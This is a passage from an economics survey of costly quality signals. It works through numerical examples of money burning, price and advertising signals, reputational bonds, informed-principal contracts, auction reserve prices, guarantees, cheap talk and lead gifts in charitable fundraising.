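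The good restaurant can charge 1.9 instead. Only 10 people come at that price, so an imitator would earn 19, less than the 20 it can get without pretending. The good restaurant earns 1.4 × 10 = 14, more than the 10 it would earn if distrusted. Around this price, λ is about 0.72, so reducing an imitator's profit by 1 costs the good restaurant 0.72 if it raises its price, compared with 1 if it burns money.

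Unlike the opening discount, which is a gift to visitors, this price drives away 65 of the 75 people the good restaurant would otherwise have served. The restaurant bears the cost of the signal as lost trade.

The same reasoning applies to advertising that attracts customers in its own right. Bagwell finds that when the good product costs more to make, its seller should at first advertise less than it would if buyers already knew the product's quality, because its willingness to lose sales distinguishes it. Its advertising should then rise as buyers learn the quality. So advertising may be associated with poor quality among new products and with good quality among established ones.

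### Repeat business brings waste back

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, opened with the television advertisement that launched Diet Coke. It showed a packed concert hall, a chorus line and highly paid celebrities, and its only message was that they had gathered for Diet Coke. Coca-Cola could have cut its price instead, so to explain the expense as a signal, Milgrom and Roberts had to show why a discount would not have been enough.

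In one model, a monopolist sells a new product in two periods. Quality is the probability that a buyer will be satisfied, and only satisfied buyers return. The monopolist chooses its opening price and how much money to burn, and buyers infer quality from both. A high-quality seller may burn money, but only if its product costs more to make than a low-quality one.

A seller that raises its opening price loses some first-time buyers. If the good product costs more to make, this loss hurts a good seller less than a bad one in the first period, because the good seller earns less on each sale. It hurts the good seller more in the second period, because more of the lost buyers would have come back. If the good product costs the same or less to make, the good seller has no first-period advantage in losing buyers, so it does best with a low opening price and no wasteful spending.

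If the good product costs somewhat more to make, the two effects work in opposite directions and can cancel out. At the price where they cancel, a small further price change costs both sellers the same amount, just as burning money does. Changing the price then deters imitation no more cheaply than burning money, and if the price has not already deterred the seller of the poor product, the seller of the good one must also burn money.

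Lai and Ng (2023), in *Does Competition Increase Advertising?*, restate the model with explicit formulas, which make it easy to work through an example. Suppose there are 1,000 potential buyers, and the most that each would pay for a satisfactory product varies evenly between 0 and 1. The good product satisfies everyone and costs 0.1 to make. The poor one satisfies half its buyers and costs nothing. Profits in the two periods count equally. A poor seller that buyers recognise earns 250 in total, so the good seller must leave an imitator with no more than that. Here are three ways to do it:

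| | Price | First-period buyers | Burned | Good seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste only | 0.55 | 450 | 121 | 284 |
| High price only | 0.79 | 211 | 0 | 291 |
| Both | 0.70 | 300 | 65 | 295 |

The first row uses the price that the good seller would charge if buyers could see quality. In the last row, the good seller makes 360 over the two periods, or 0.6 on each of 600 sales, and burns 65. An imitator would sell 300 units in the first period and 150 in the second, take in 315, and have 250 left after burning 65.

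At a price of 0.6, an increase of 0.01 would cost the good seller about 2 and an imitator about 3, so the good seller should keep raising its price. At 0.7, the same increase would cost each of them about 6. Above 0.7, it would cost the good seller more than the imitator, so the good seller sets its price at 0.7 and burns 65.

In this example, the good seller's best combination of price and spending includes waste only if its product costs between 0 and about 0.14 to make. The amount burned falls as the cost rises, and above 0.14 a high price alone deters imitation. At a cost of 0.1, burning money raises the good seller's profit only from 291 to 295. Milgrom and Roberts's model explains why a seller might burn money when it could change its price, but the seller in this example would lose little by relying on price alone.

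The model assumes that the seller will still be in business when buyers return. Lai and Ng show that a risk of failure can reduce or increase the amount burned. If both sellers in the example have a 20% chance of failing before the second period, the amount burned falls from 65 to 54, mainly because first-time buyers are less valuable. If only the poor seller is at risk, with a 50% chance of failing, the amount rises to 103. The good seller then has a larger advantage in repeat business, so it prefers to cut its price to 0.63, win more customers, and burn more to keep the poor seller from imitating it.

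In this model, the seller burns money only at the launch, because returning buyers already know that they like the product. Bagwell describes a model by Horstmann and MacDonald (1994) with the opposite timing. In that model, using a product once gives buyers only a rough idea of its quality, and the good and poor products cost the same to make. When the product is new, the good seller cannot distinguish itself from the poor one. By the second period, the good seller has more satisfied customers, so it can charge a high price and advertise, although the poor seller sometimes does the same.

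### Informed buyers and uncertain costs

Repeat business matters because it makes profit depend on actual quality as well as reputation. A few informed buyers can have the same effect in a single period. In Laurent Linnemer's 2002 model, some buyers already know the product's quality, so the seller of a poor product can't deceive them. A good seller that raises its price loses some of these informed customers, whom an imitator would never have had. This loss plays the same role as lost repeat business in Milgrom and Roberts's model. If the good product costs more to make and the share of informed buyers is neither very small nor very large, the good seller may combine a high price with wasteful spending.

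*Dissipative Advertising Signals Quality even without Repeat Purchases* (Linnemer, 2008) later gave a reason to burn money that does not require repeat customers or informed buyers. The cost of making a new product depends on how well its development went, so some poor products may be expensive to make and some good ones cheap. The earlier models instead assume that every poor product costs the same to make and that buyers know that cost.

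This undermines the motorway restaurant's high price as a signal. A price of 1.9 deterred a poor restaurant that had no cost of serving visitors. But a badly run poor restaurant, which also spends 0.5 on each visitor, would imitate the good one, because it earns only 10 when distrusted and would earn 14, the same as the good restaurant, by charging 1.9 to 10 visitors. A higher price would attract high-cost imitators, and a lower price would attract low-cost ones.

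In Linnemer's solution, the good seller sets the price at which it sells as many units as a poor seller with the same costs would, and then burns the extra profit. In the example, the good restaurant charges 1.8, which brings in 20 visitors, the same number that a distrusted restaurant serves at a price of 1. Any restaurant that did this would take in 0.8 more per visitor, or 16 more in total, whatever its costs. If the good restaurant burns 16, no poor restaurant gains by copying it. But the good restaurant then keeps only 26 − 16 = 10, which is what it would have earned if nobody had trusted it. Linnemer proves that profit in the model always depends on the seller's costs and not on its quality, because signalling uses up everything that quality adds.

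### Two rivals

In the models so far, buyers might mistake the good seller for an imitator, but the seller has no actual competitor. *Price Competition and Advertising Signals* (Hertzendorf and Overgaard, 1999) puts two firms in the same market, one with a better product than the other. Both firms know which product is better, while buyers know only that one of them is. The products cost the same to make and each buyer purchases at most once, conditions under which a monopolist could not signal its quality.

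A firm with a better product than its rival can signal its quality by raising its price. The higher price makes imitation less profitable because fewer people will buy at that price. It also makes not imitating more profitable, since some customers switch to the cheaper product and its seller can raise its own price. Burning money only makes imitation more expensive. If the products differ a lot in quality, the better firm therefore relies on price alone.

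If the products are close substitutes, a small price rise drives too many customers to the rival. Hertzendorf and Overgaard show that price alone cannot then show buyers which firm is better, so the better firm has to burn money. As the quality gap narrows, the amount rises and then falls towards zero, because there is little to gain from proving that a product is slightly better. Waste should therefore be greatest when the quality gap is moderate, so a simple comparison of advertising with quality could miss this pattern.

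The firm with the worse product also benefits from being recognised. If buyers can't tell the products apart, the firms can compete only on price, and the price falls until neither makes a profit. Once buyers know which is better, some will pay more for it and others will choose the cheaper one, so both firms make a profit. But in the restaurant example, the poor restaurant gained nothing when visitors learned its quality.

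Fluet and Garella reached a related result in 2002 for products that cost more to make at higher quality. According to Bagwell, the higher-quality firm advertises in every separating equilibrium unless the quality gap is too large.

### Spending as a bond

In all these models, the seller cannot change its quality during the game, and its spending reveals that quality. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) connects spending to quality differently. In its model, each firm chooses in every period whether to supply good or poor quality, and no court enforces its promises. Buyers discover poor quality only after they have paid, but they then tell everyone else, and nobody buys from that firm again.

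Suppose a good meal costs 6 to provide and a poor one costs 2. If competition drove the price of a meal sold as good down to 6, an honest restaurant would make no profit. It would lose nothing by serving poor meals for one period and then closing, so customers would have no reason to trust it. The price must be high enough that the restaurant would rather keep its future profits than gain once from serving poor meals.

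Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality When Buyers Do Not Know the Sellers' Cost?*, give a simple version for a firm that sells one unit per period. Let *r* be the interest rate per period, with money changing hands at the end of each period. The present values of the two strategies are

honesty: (p − c(H))/r

cheating: (p − c(L))/(1 + r)

They are equal at the price

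p* = c(H) + r(c(H) − c(L))

With interest at 10%, p* = 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.4. An honest restaurant makes 0.4 per period forever, which is worth 4 today. A cheat makes 4.4 once at the end of the period, which is also worth 4 today. Klein and Leffler compare the extra 0.4 to "protection money" that customers pay to be treated honestly.

New restaurants would like a share of this profit, but they can't win customers by charging less than 6.4, because customers would see that a restaurant charging less had more to gain by cheating than by staying honest. Klein and Leffler argued that firms would instead compete the profit away by spending on things such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop. A restaurant could spend up to 4 this way and still earn a normal return on its outlay. If it then cheated, it would lose the future income that was supposed to repay the outlay, which is why Klein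 and Leffler likened the spending to collateral.

The prospect of losing future profit keeps the restaurant honest, not the carpet itself, since the money spent on the carpet is gone whatever the restaurant does next. But the carpet must have little resale value, as must a bank's marble, because an owner who could resell either at full price would get the money back after cheating.

Even so, this argument does not at first explain pure waste. Klein and Leffler initially assumed that customers know what a good meal costs to make, so they can tell whether the price is high enough to keep a restaurant honest. Competition then favours sunk spending that customers enjoy. Customers would be indifferent between a restaurant with a useless ornament and one without, so no restaurant would buy one. Firms can also use their equipment as collateral. A firm that buys a specialised machine instead of renting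 it has more to lose if its customers leave, so it may need a smaller price premium or none.

Useless ornaments serve a purpose only when customers do not know the seller's costs. A restaurant that charges 6.4 might be earning a premium, or its kitchen might be inefficient. Klein and Leffler suggested that a luxurious shopfront would help customers tell the difference, because a firm that made little on each sale could not expect to recover the expense.

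The arrangement also depends on the restaurant having no known closing date. If everyone knew the date, the restaurant would cheat in its last period. Customers would expect this and stay away, so it would have nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier period. Trust can survive if customers know that the restaurant will close some day but not when.

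### A gap in the argument, and a repair

Rasmusen and Perri accept that a high price can keep firms honest, but they deny that competition would lead firms to spend the resulting profit on luxuries if customers knew the firms' costs. A member of a price-fixing cartel may offer customers extras to win business from the other members. In Klein and Leffler's model, a useless ornament wins no business, because customers already expect good meals from the established restaurants and neither enjoy the ornament nor learn anything from it. So the restaurants that customers happen to trust keep earning the profits, and newcomers can't get in because customers expect them to cheat.

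Rasmusen and Perri give the luxury a purpose by assuming that firms differ in ways customers cannot see. *Premium* firms produce good quality more cheaply than *Discount* firms. In the restaurant example, suppose a good meal costs a Premium firm 6 and a poor one costs it 2, while a good meal costs a Discount firm 8. At a price of 6.4, the Discount firm would lose money by serving good meals, but it might still enter, serve poor meals for one period and disappear.

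Conspicuous spending on entry prevents this. If the Discount firm can also produce a poor meal for 2, it would make 6.4 − 2 = 4.4 before customers caught it. Customers can therefore trust restaurants that spend 4.4 on sunk luxuries at the end of their first period. The present value of that spending is 4, which equals the value to a Premium firm of trading honestly at 6.4. The luxury uses up all the profit, as Klein and Leffler had predicted, but it does so because it separates the two kinds of firm. As in other signalling games, this is one of several equilibria.

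Premium firms keep some profit if they can also produce poor meals more cheaply than Discount firms. If a poor meal costs a Discount firm 3, the firm would make only 3.4 by cheating. A luxury costing 3.4 is then enough to keep it out, and a Premium firm keeps profit worth 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 today.

If Discount firms can produce poor meals more cheaply than Premium firms, the repair fails. A Discount firm that could produce a poor meal for 1 would make 5.4 by cheating, so only a luxury costing at least 5.4 would deter it. A Premium firm can't recover more than 4.4 from honest trading at that price, so it would not pay for the luxury. Schmalensee's objection to Nelson applies here too, because spending cannot identify the honest firms if the cheats make more from each sale.

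## Models of a designer who signals through the rules it sets

Besides prices and luxuries, designers choose the contract or the rules of the sale, and participants can draw conclusions from those. In *Neo-Optimum*, Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) give the example of a seller who includes a warranty. A buyer may pay more both because the warranty covers a breakdown and because the offer suggests that the product is good.

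A designer without private information can work out how participants would behave under each set of rules and pick the best set. In the informed-principal problem, the designer has private information, so participants' behaviour also depends on what they infer from the rules. Those inferences depend on the rules that each type of designer would have proposed.

Suppose the owner of a restaurant wants to sell it. A good restaurant has a 90% chance of surviving the next year and a poor one has a 50% chance. A restaurant that survives is worth 100 to a buyer and one that closes is worth nothing, so a good restaurant is worth 90 on average and a poor one 50. Only the owner knows which kind it is. The owner proposes a contract, and the buyer accepts if they expect to at least break even.

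Burning money can't help the good owner here. The owner sells only once, so trust is worth 40 to good and poor owners alike.

A good owner can signal quality by keeping a share of the restaurant. Suppose owners need cash, so that each 1 of value they keep is worth only 0.8 to them. A good owner could keep 80% of a restaurant worth 90 and sell the other 20% at its fair price of 18, for a total of 18 + 0.8 × 72 = 75.6. A poor owner who did the same would have 18 + 0.8 × 40 = 50, no more than they could get by openly selling a poor restaurant. A buyer can therefore take the retained share as evidence of quality. If the good owner kept any less, poor owners would imitate the offer, so this is the least-cost separating contract. It costs the good owner 14.4 compared with selling the whole restaurant for 90.

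### The same proposal from every type

A designer that wants to conceal its information must propose the same rules whatever it knows, but what it knows may affect which rules it prefers. Myerson described this dilemma in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (1983). His solution, the *inscrutability principle*, is that the designer loses nothing by proposing rules that don't reveal its information, because it can build any later choice into the rules.

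Suppose that good owners would propose to keep 80%, and poor owners would propose to sell everything for 50. Both types could instead propose the same contract, which commits the buyer and then lets the owner choose either option. Good owners would choose to keep 80%, and poor owners would be content to sell everything, so everyone would end up as before. The buyer would accept because he breaks even on each option when the intended type chooses it. He would learn nothing about the owner's type from the proposal, only from the owner's later choice.

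A menu can also achieve more than separate proposals. A buyer who can tell a poor owner's proposal from a good owner's will refuse to pay more than 50 for a poor restaurant. But a buyer who has to accept or refuse the whole menu needs to break even only on average. If 80% of restaurants are good, the menu could contain these options:

| | Share kept | Price of the rest | Owner ends up with | Buyer's profit |
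|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good owner's option | 60% | 34 | 77.2 | 2 |
| Poor owner's option | none | 58 | 58 | −8 |

The buyer gains 2 four times out of five and loses 8 otherwise, and so breaks even on average. Both types of owner do better than under separate proposals, which gave them 75.6 and 50.

The principle assumes that everyone accepts the proposal. Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, consider cases where anyone can publicly refuse, as when a litigant insists on a trial. Refusing may be a signal too, perhaps of a strong case, so the best proposal may be one that some types turn down. Balzer and Schneider show that the parties can restore full acceptance if they can store information and commit to releasing some of it after a refusal.

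### Information that does not affect participants

Some private information matters only to the designer. For example, an auctioneer may know what it would lose by failing to sell an item, but this doesn't change what the item is worth to bidders. Economists call this private values. Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, found that a designer with such information generally does strictly better than it would if the other side knew the information too.

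The auctioneer can gain by hiding its type because this loosens two constraints on the rules. Bidders must not expect to lose by taking part, and a bidder who values the item highly must not gain by pretending to value it less. The rules must satisfy both constraints for the auctioneer's actual type if bidders know it, but each constraint needs to hold only on average across the types if they don't.

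Suppose an auctioneer is equally likely to be type A or type B. Relaxing the participation constraint by one unit is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, while relaxing the other constraint by one unit is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. The rules can then violate the participation constraint by one unit if the auctioneer is A and leave one unit to spare if it is B, and do the opposite with the other constraint. Both constraints hold on average, and each type gains 3 and gives up 1. Maskin and Tirole describe this as an economy in which the designer's types trade with one another.

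The designer's types have nothing to trade if they place the same relative value on the two constraints, as they can when everyone's payoff is linear in money. Mylovanov and Tröger (2008), in *Optimal Auction Design and Irrelevance of Private Information*, study auctions where it makes no difference whether the designer's information is private.

### Information about quality

The restaurant owner's information affects the buyer, a case economists call common values. An owner with a bad restaurant wants to hide its quality, and an owner with a good one may have to accept a worse contract to reveal it.

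Maskin and Tirole (1992), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, found that the least-cost separating contract sets a minimum payoff for each type of owner in this case. An owner can always offer the contract's two options as a menu. The buyer will accept the menu regardless of what they believe about the restaurant, because neither option loses them money when chosen by the type it is meant for. No type will therefore accept less than the menu gives it. Maskin and Tirole showed that the possible equilibrium outcomes are those in which every type does at least this well.

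If 80% of restaurants are good, there are many such outcomes. The worst for the owners is the separating contract, which gives them 75.6 and 50. The best is pooling, in which every owner sells the whole restaurant for its average value of 82. In general, if a share *b* of restaurants is good, the good owner prefers pooling when

50 + 40*b* > 75.6

which means that more than 64% of restaurants must be good. Below that, no menu improves on the separating contract for both types.

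Theorists disagree about which outcome to expect when pooling is better. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) argue that a designer who sets the rules can also steer participants towards a favourable equilibrium. They find it implausible that a designer would propose rules that leave all its types worse off than other available rules would. Ordinary equilibrium analysis still allows this, because participants might respond to the better proposal by assuming the worst about the designer. In a version of Spence's job market where the worker proposes the contract, Mylovanov and Tröger's test selects either least-cost separation or the best pooling contract, whichever the abler worker prefers.

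Nishimura's *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading* (2019) finds the opposite for a sale between one seller and one buyer. It uses a test in the tradition of Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion, and only the equilibrium that is worst for the seller passes. The disagreement resembles the one over rare poor types in simple signalling games, and it persists even when the designer can write the whole contract.

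### Signalling with a reserve price

An auctioneer can signal quality by announcing a high reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell. Jullien and Mariotti (2002), in *Auction and the Informed Seller Problem*, and Cai, Riley and Ye (2007), in *Reserve Price Signaling*, worked this out independently. In both models, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or the reserve price if that is higher.

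For example, a seller might own a painting whose quality *q* lies between 0 and 100. The painting is worth *q* to the seller if it goes unsold, and *q* plus a personal taste to each of two bidders. Tastes vary evenly between 0 and 100, and only the bidder knows their own.

If bidders could see the quality, the best reserve price would be *q* + 50. The painting would then go unsold a quarter of the time, when both bidders' tastes are below 50. But if bidders believed the quality these reserve prices implied, the seller of a worthless painting could set a reserve of 100 and pass it off as one of quality 50, raising the seller's expected revenue from about 42 to 79.

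A lavish catalogue would not solve the problem, because with the chance of a sale fixed at 75%, passing for quality 50 instead of 0 is worth 37.5 to a seller whatever the painting's true quality. A higher reserve price does distinguish between sellers, because it makes them more likely to have to keep the painting. The seller of a good painting loses less when this happens, since the painting is still worth having.

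To find the separating reserve prices, measure quality and taste on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *m* be the lowest taste at which a bidder will meet the reserve. The reserve price is then *q* + *m*, and the painting sells with probability 1 − *m*². In equilibrium, a seller must not gain by setting a slightly higher reserve and passing for slightly better. This requires

(1 − *m*²) × d*q*/d*m* = 2*m*(2*m* − 1), with *m* = ½ at *q* = 0

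The left side is the benefit of a better reputation, which the seller collects only if the painting sells. The right side is the cost of the higher reserve. The seller loses the sale if the keener bidder's taste is just at the cut-off, but gets a higher price if only one bidder is above it. The solution is

*q* = 3 ln[(1 + *m*)/1.5] − ln[(1 − *m*)/0.5] − 4(*m* − ½)

On the original scale, it gives these results:

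| Quality | Reserve if quality is visible | Reserve as a signal | Chance of no sale as a signal | Seller's expected gain from the auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 25% | 42 |
| 20 | 70 | 97 | 60% | 31 |
| 50 | 100 | 136 | 75% | 22 |
| 100 | 150 | 193 | 86% | 13 |

If bidders could see the quality, every seller would gain 42 from the auction. Having to signal costs the seller of a quality-50 painting almost half of that. The seller of a worthless painting would gain only about 35 by imitating the reserve price of 136, so they prefer to set an honest reserve and gain 42.

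The seller doesn't burn any money, but the lost sales are still a waste, because each one leaves a painting with its owner when a bidder values it more. Jullien and Mariotti compare this with Leland and Pyle's 1977 model, in which an entrepreneur signals by keeping shares in a project, as the restaurant owner did.

In ordinary auction theory, the best reserve price does not depend on the number of bidders, and it hardly matters when there are many, because competition sets the price. Cai and colleagues found that when the reserve is a signal, it rises with the number of bidders under certain conditions. With ten bidders, a painting of quality 50 sells at exactly the reserve price about 36% of the time, compared with 1% for a worthless painting. *Corrigendum to "Reserve price signaling"* (Lamy, 2010) identified an error in the result about the number of bidders, which does not extend as claimed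 to auctions where bidders could learn from one another's information. The separating equilibrium still holds.

*Auction Design by an Informed Seller* (Zhao, 2018) finds that even when sellers can choose any rules, reserve prices are still the least costly way for sellers of better items to separate themselves.

### Weaknesses of the reserve price as a signal

Jullien and Mariotti also found equilibria with partial pooling, in which sellers with items below some quality all set the same reserve price and sellers with better items set reserves that reveal their quality. Complete pooling is impossible in their model because the owner of the best item never wants to sell, while the owner of the worst always does.

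A seller may also ask a high price for reasons unrelated to quality. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026), sellers differ in the quality of their item and in how much they value it themselves, and they can communicate quality only through the price. If all sellers charged the prices that would be best with visible quality, some sellers who value their poor items highly would pass themselves off as sellers of good items who value them less. The same problem arises in Linnemer's model, where production costs are uncertain.

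Sellers could avoid costly signalling by keeping the reserve price secret, because bidders can't draw conclusions from a price they don't see. Guan and Xu's *Reserve Price Signaling With Public Information* (2026) estimates a signalling model with data from a large online car auction platform. Its simulations predict that secret reserve prices would raise both sellers' payoffs and the probability of sale. More direct evidence that public reserves lose sales comes from Choi, Nesheim and Rasul's *Reserve Price Effects in Auctions* (2016), which used jumps in the reserve prices of 260,000 online used-car auctions to isolate their effect. Higher reserves attracted fewer bidders and left more cars unsold, but raised the expected price of those that did sell. These results show what sellers give up by signalling with a high reserve, but they don't establish that bidders treat the reserve as a signal.

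Another remedy is to let someone without private information run the sale. Jullien and Mariotti consider a broker with a monopoly on auctions who knows nothing about the item, so the broker's choice of rules can't reveal bad news about it. The broker screens sellers by charging a fee that depends on the reserve price, set so that each type of seller chooses a different reserve. The broker refuses to sell the best items in order to earn more from the others. Even so, if sellers' information does not vary too much, items sell more often on average through the broker than when sellers run their own auctions.

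### Promises that cost only a poor designer

The restaurant owner could also promise to compensate the buyer if the restaurant closes within a year. If the owner promises 100, the buyer's whole loss, the buyer is sure to end up with either a working restaurant worth 100 or 100 in compensation, and so will pay 100 whatever they believe about the restaurant's quality.

| | Price | Average payout | Owner keeps |
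|---|---|---|---|
| Good owner with the guarantee | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Poor owner with the guarantee | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Poor owner without it | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The good owner ends up with 90, the same as if the buyer could see the quality. The good owner sometimes has to pay out, but the higher price covers this. The poor owner gains nothing by offering the guarantee, and would lose a little if the promised payment were slightly above 100. Since the price is also 100, a money-back guarantee would work equally well.

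The guarantee costs the good owner less than keeping 80% of the restaurant, which cost 14.4. Keeping a share also exposes poor owners to their own restaurant's failure, but every owner who keeps one has to go without cash.

The waste ratio of the guarantee is therefore zero. The guarantee can still be an honest signal, because a signal has to be costly only for those who would use it to deceive. Biologists had long debated the *handicap principle*, which holds that a signal such as the peacock's train is honest because only strong animals can bear the burden. In 2001, Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom showed, for animal signals and human language, that honest signallers need not bear any cost in equilibrium, as long as a dishonest signal would cost more than it gained. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues,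 2023) continues this argument. So a lavish display does not show that lavishness was necessary, and participants may reasonably wonder why a designer that could have offered a guarantee chose marble instead.

### When promises fail

If no court or other authority will make the owner pay out on a guarantee, the owner of a bad restaurant can offer one as freely as the owner of a good one, and the guarantee is cheap talk. Enforcement also requires evidence. A court can establish that a restaurant has closed, but a diner would struggle to prove that a meal was dull.

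Whoever gives the guarantee must also have enough money to pay when a claim is made. Suppose everyone knows that an owner could pay at most 60 after a closure. A trusted owner could then sell for 90 + 6 = 96. A poor owner would pay out 30 on average and keep 66, which is more than the 50 available without pretending, so the guarantee no longer separates the types. The owner could solve this by depositing 100 with a third party in advance, but an owner who is selling the restaurant to raise cash may not have 100. A bank has a more basic problem, because it would have to compensate depositors in the same event that leaves it without assets.

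Buyers may also misuse a guarantee. Suppose the restaurant is 20 percentage points less likely to survive unless the new owner works hard, and the effort costs them 4. With no guarantee, working hard saves them 20 on average, so it is worth the effort. With a full guarantee, they lose nothing if the restaurant closes, so they have no reason to work hard. They will work hard only if the promised payment is at most 80, which leaves them with at least 20 to lose.

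After subtracting the cost of effort, a good restaurant is worth 86 and a poor one 46. With a guarantee of 80, an owner who is trusted can charge 86 + 8 = 94. A poor owner would pay out 40 on average and keep 54, so they would still gain 8 by pretending to be good. The good owner can remove this gain by burning 8, which leaves them with 78. With a full guarantee, the good owner would not need to burn anything, but they would keep only 70 because their restaurant would close 30% of the time.

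Even here, the owner could cut the price by 8 instead of wasting 8, as with the restaurant's opening discount. Waste is a last resort for designers who can neither make an enforceable promise nor signal well enough through the price. It still works on its own only if trust is worth more to the good designer than to the bad one.

### Burning money while talking

A designer that burns money can also talk, and may use the two together. Austen-Smith and Banks (2000), in *Cheap talk and burned money*, added money burning to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk, in which the sender's and receiver's interests partly coincide. For example, a supplier may know how much stock a shop can sell and want it to order slightly more than that.

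Let the right order be *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The shop wants to order *t*, while the supplier wants an order of *t* + *x*. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the actual order and the one it wants. Suppose *x* is 0.1. If the supplier named an exact figure, it would exaggerate, and the shop would not believe it. But it can credibly say whether *t* is above or below 0.3. The shop then orders the middle of that range, which is 0.65 or 0.15. At *t* = 0.3 the supplier wants an order of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers the larger order when *t* is above 0.3 and the smaller one when *t* is below, so it has no reason to lie.

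Austen-Smith and Banks showed that a supplier who can burn money can reveal *t* exactly. When the shop orders *t*, a slightly larger order is worth 2*x* per extra unit to the supplier, so the amount burned must rise by 2*x* per unit of *t* to remove the gain from exaggerating. The supplier therefore burns 2*xt*, which averages *x*.

Karamychev and Visser (2016), in *Optimal signaling with cheap talk and money burning*, asked whether the supplier would want to burn money to reveal *t* fully. With *x* at 0.1, its average loss from full revelation is 0.11, of which 0.10 is burned money. Its average loss would be only 0.093 if it said nothing, and 0.041 if it said only whether *t* was above or below 0.3. Karamychev and Visser proved that full revelation is never best for the sender in their general model, and that in this version the supplier does best by being vague about every value of *t*.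 The shop would prefer full revelation, since it gets the information without paying for it.

The supplier may still burn a little money to make its vague statements more useful. This is worthwhile only when *x* is close to a level at which talk alone could support one more message. One such level is 1/24, or about 0.0417. If *x* is 0.042, talk alone supports three messages. The supplier's best plan is to use four and burn 0.0055 when it sends the second, which it does 11% of the time. This lowers its average loss only from 0.0157 to 0.0156.

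Full revelation can be best for the sender if the receiver suffers a large extra loss when its action exceeds *t*. Karamychev and Visser show that the receiver then responds to a vague message with the lowest action consistent with it. The supplier in the example wants large orders, so it prefers to burn money and send a precise message.

Talk is useful in this model because the supplier does not want the largest possible order, whereas a poor bank wants as much trust as it can get. Karamychev and Visser cite a 2007 result by Navin Kartik that, in the supplier's model, if talk cannot influence the receiver without money burning, making money burning available does not change that.

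## Models of a spender who does not know the quality

A designer's spending can reveal only what the designer knows, so a publisher that doesn't know whether a first novel is good can't reveal its quality through a grand launch. The launch may still show that the publisher is rich, or that it would earn a lot if the book sold, but this helps readers judge the book only if such publishers tend to have better books.

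Many designers know only a little about their quality. Suppose the owner of a new restaurant can't judge the food and asks a friend, whose verdict is right 70% of the time. If 40% of restaurants are good, as before, a favourable verdict raises the chance that the restaurant is good to 61%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 22%. Even if only owners with favourable verdicts buy chandeliers, visitors who see one can be only 61% sure of a good meal. The chandelier then attracts about 31 extra first visits, compared with 80 when owners know their quality. Those visits are worth about 50 to an owner with a favourable verdict and 38 to one with an unfavourable verdict, so a luxury separates the two only if it costs between 38 and 50, compared with between 80 and 160 when owners know their quality. If the friend's verdict were no better than a coin toss, no luxury would separate them at any cost.

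### Paying to find out

Someone who does not know the quality can sometimes pay to learn it. Fundraisers for a new building often start by announcing one very large donation. *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni, 2006) explains this as a signal from a donor who has investigated the project. The charity makes no choices in the model. A project may be useless, of low quality or of high quality. Any donor can find out which by studying the plans or hiring experts, but this costs money.

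A donor who has investigated the quality has a motive to exaggerate it. Everyone can use the building no matter who pays for it, so each donor wants the others to give more. A donor who discovers that the quality is low still wants the others to think it is high, because they would then pay for a bigger building.

For example, suppose two donors have 100 each, and each one's payoff is

√(money kept) + *v* × √(total donations)

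where *v* is 1 if the quality is high and ½ if it is low. One of them, the leader, has investigated at negligible cost and gives first.

| Leader gives | Follower believes quality is | Follower gives | Total | Leader's payoff if quality is high | Leader's payoff if quality is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 | low | 11.1 | 22.2 | 14.1 | 11.8 |
| 33.3 | high | 33.3 | 66.7 | 16.3 | 12.2 |
| 43 | high | 28.5 | 71.5 | 16.0 | 11.8 |

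If both donors could see that the quality was high, each would give 33.3. But a leader who had found low quality would also give 33.3 if the follower would believe it, because this would raise the leader's payoff from 11.8 to 12.2. The follower therefore has no reason to trust a gift of that size. A gift becomes credible only at about 43, where a leader who found low quality no longer gains by pretending and a leader who found high quality still does better than by giving 11.1.

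The gift pays for the project, so it is not wasted as marble is. Total donations end up higher than if everyone had known the quality from the start. This is an improvement, because donors who rely on one another give too little. The best total for the two donors together is about 133.

The follower's payoff is 16.9 and the leader's is 16.0, so each donor would rather follow. Andreoni treats the choice of leader as a waiting game. The longer donors wait, the less time remains to enjoy the building and the fewer people would still pay for it, until only the richest person would. Nobody else will step in just before that point, so the richest person gains nothing by waiting for them. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date, so the richest person leads at once. If donors don't know one another's costs of investigating, the richest few may each wait for another to go first.

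A richer leader also has to give more. If one donor had 110 and the other had 90, the leader's gift would be credible only if it left the leader with about 57. The richer donor would have to give about 53 as leader, and the poorer donor about 33. Total donations would be the same whichever of them led.

The leader might prefer to pay for everyone else to investigate, but the followers would refuse, because the leader has to give more when they are uninformed, which lets them give less. Subsidising lead gifts would not help, because a gift is credible only if the leader makes a real sacrifice. A leader could also announce a gift and never pay it, so charities collect the money first or make the pledge legally binding.

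Andreoni acknowledges that if high quality is likely enough, a leader may prefer to make an ordinary gift, which shows only that the project is worth building. This is another form of the dispute over rare poor types. Andreoni argues that this outcome would not last if the leader could give again later, because followers would watch for a second gift.

In *The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002), the charity does know its quality but cannot show it directly. It can only decide whether to announce the first donation, and a worthless charity will copy any policy that attracts money. The announcement is still useful because it shows later donors what the first donor gave after investigating.

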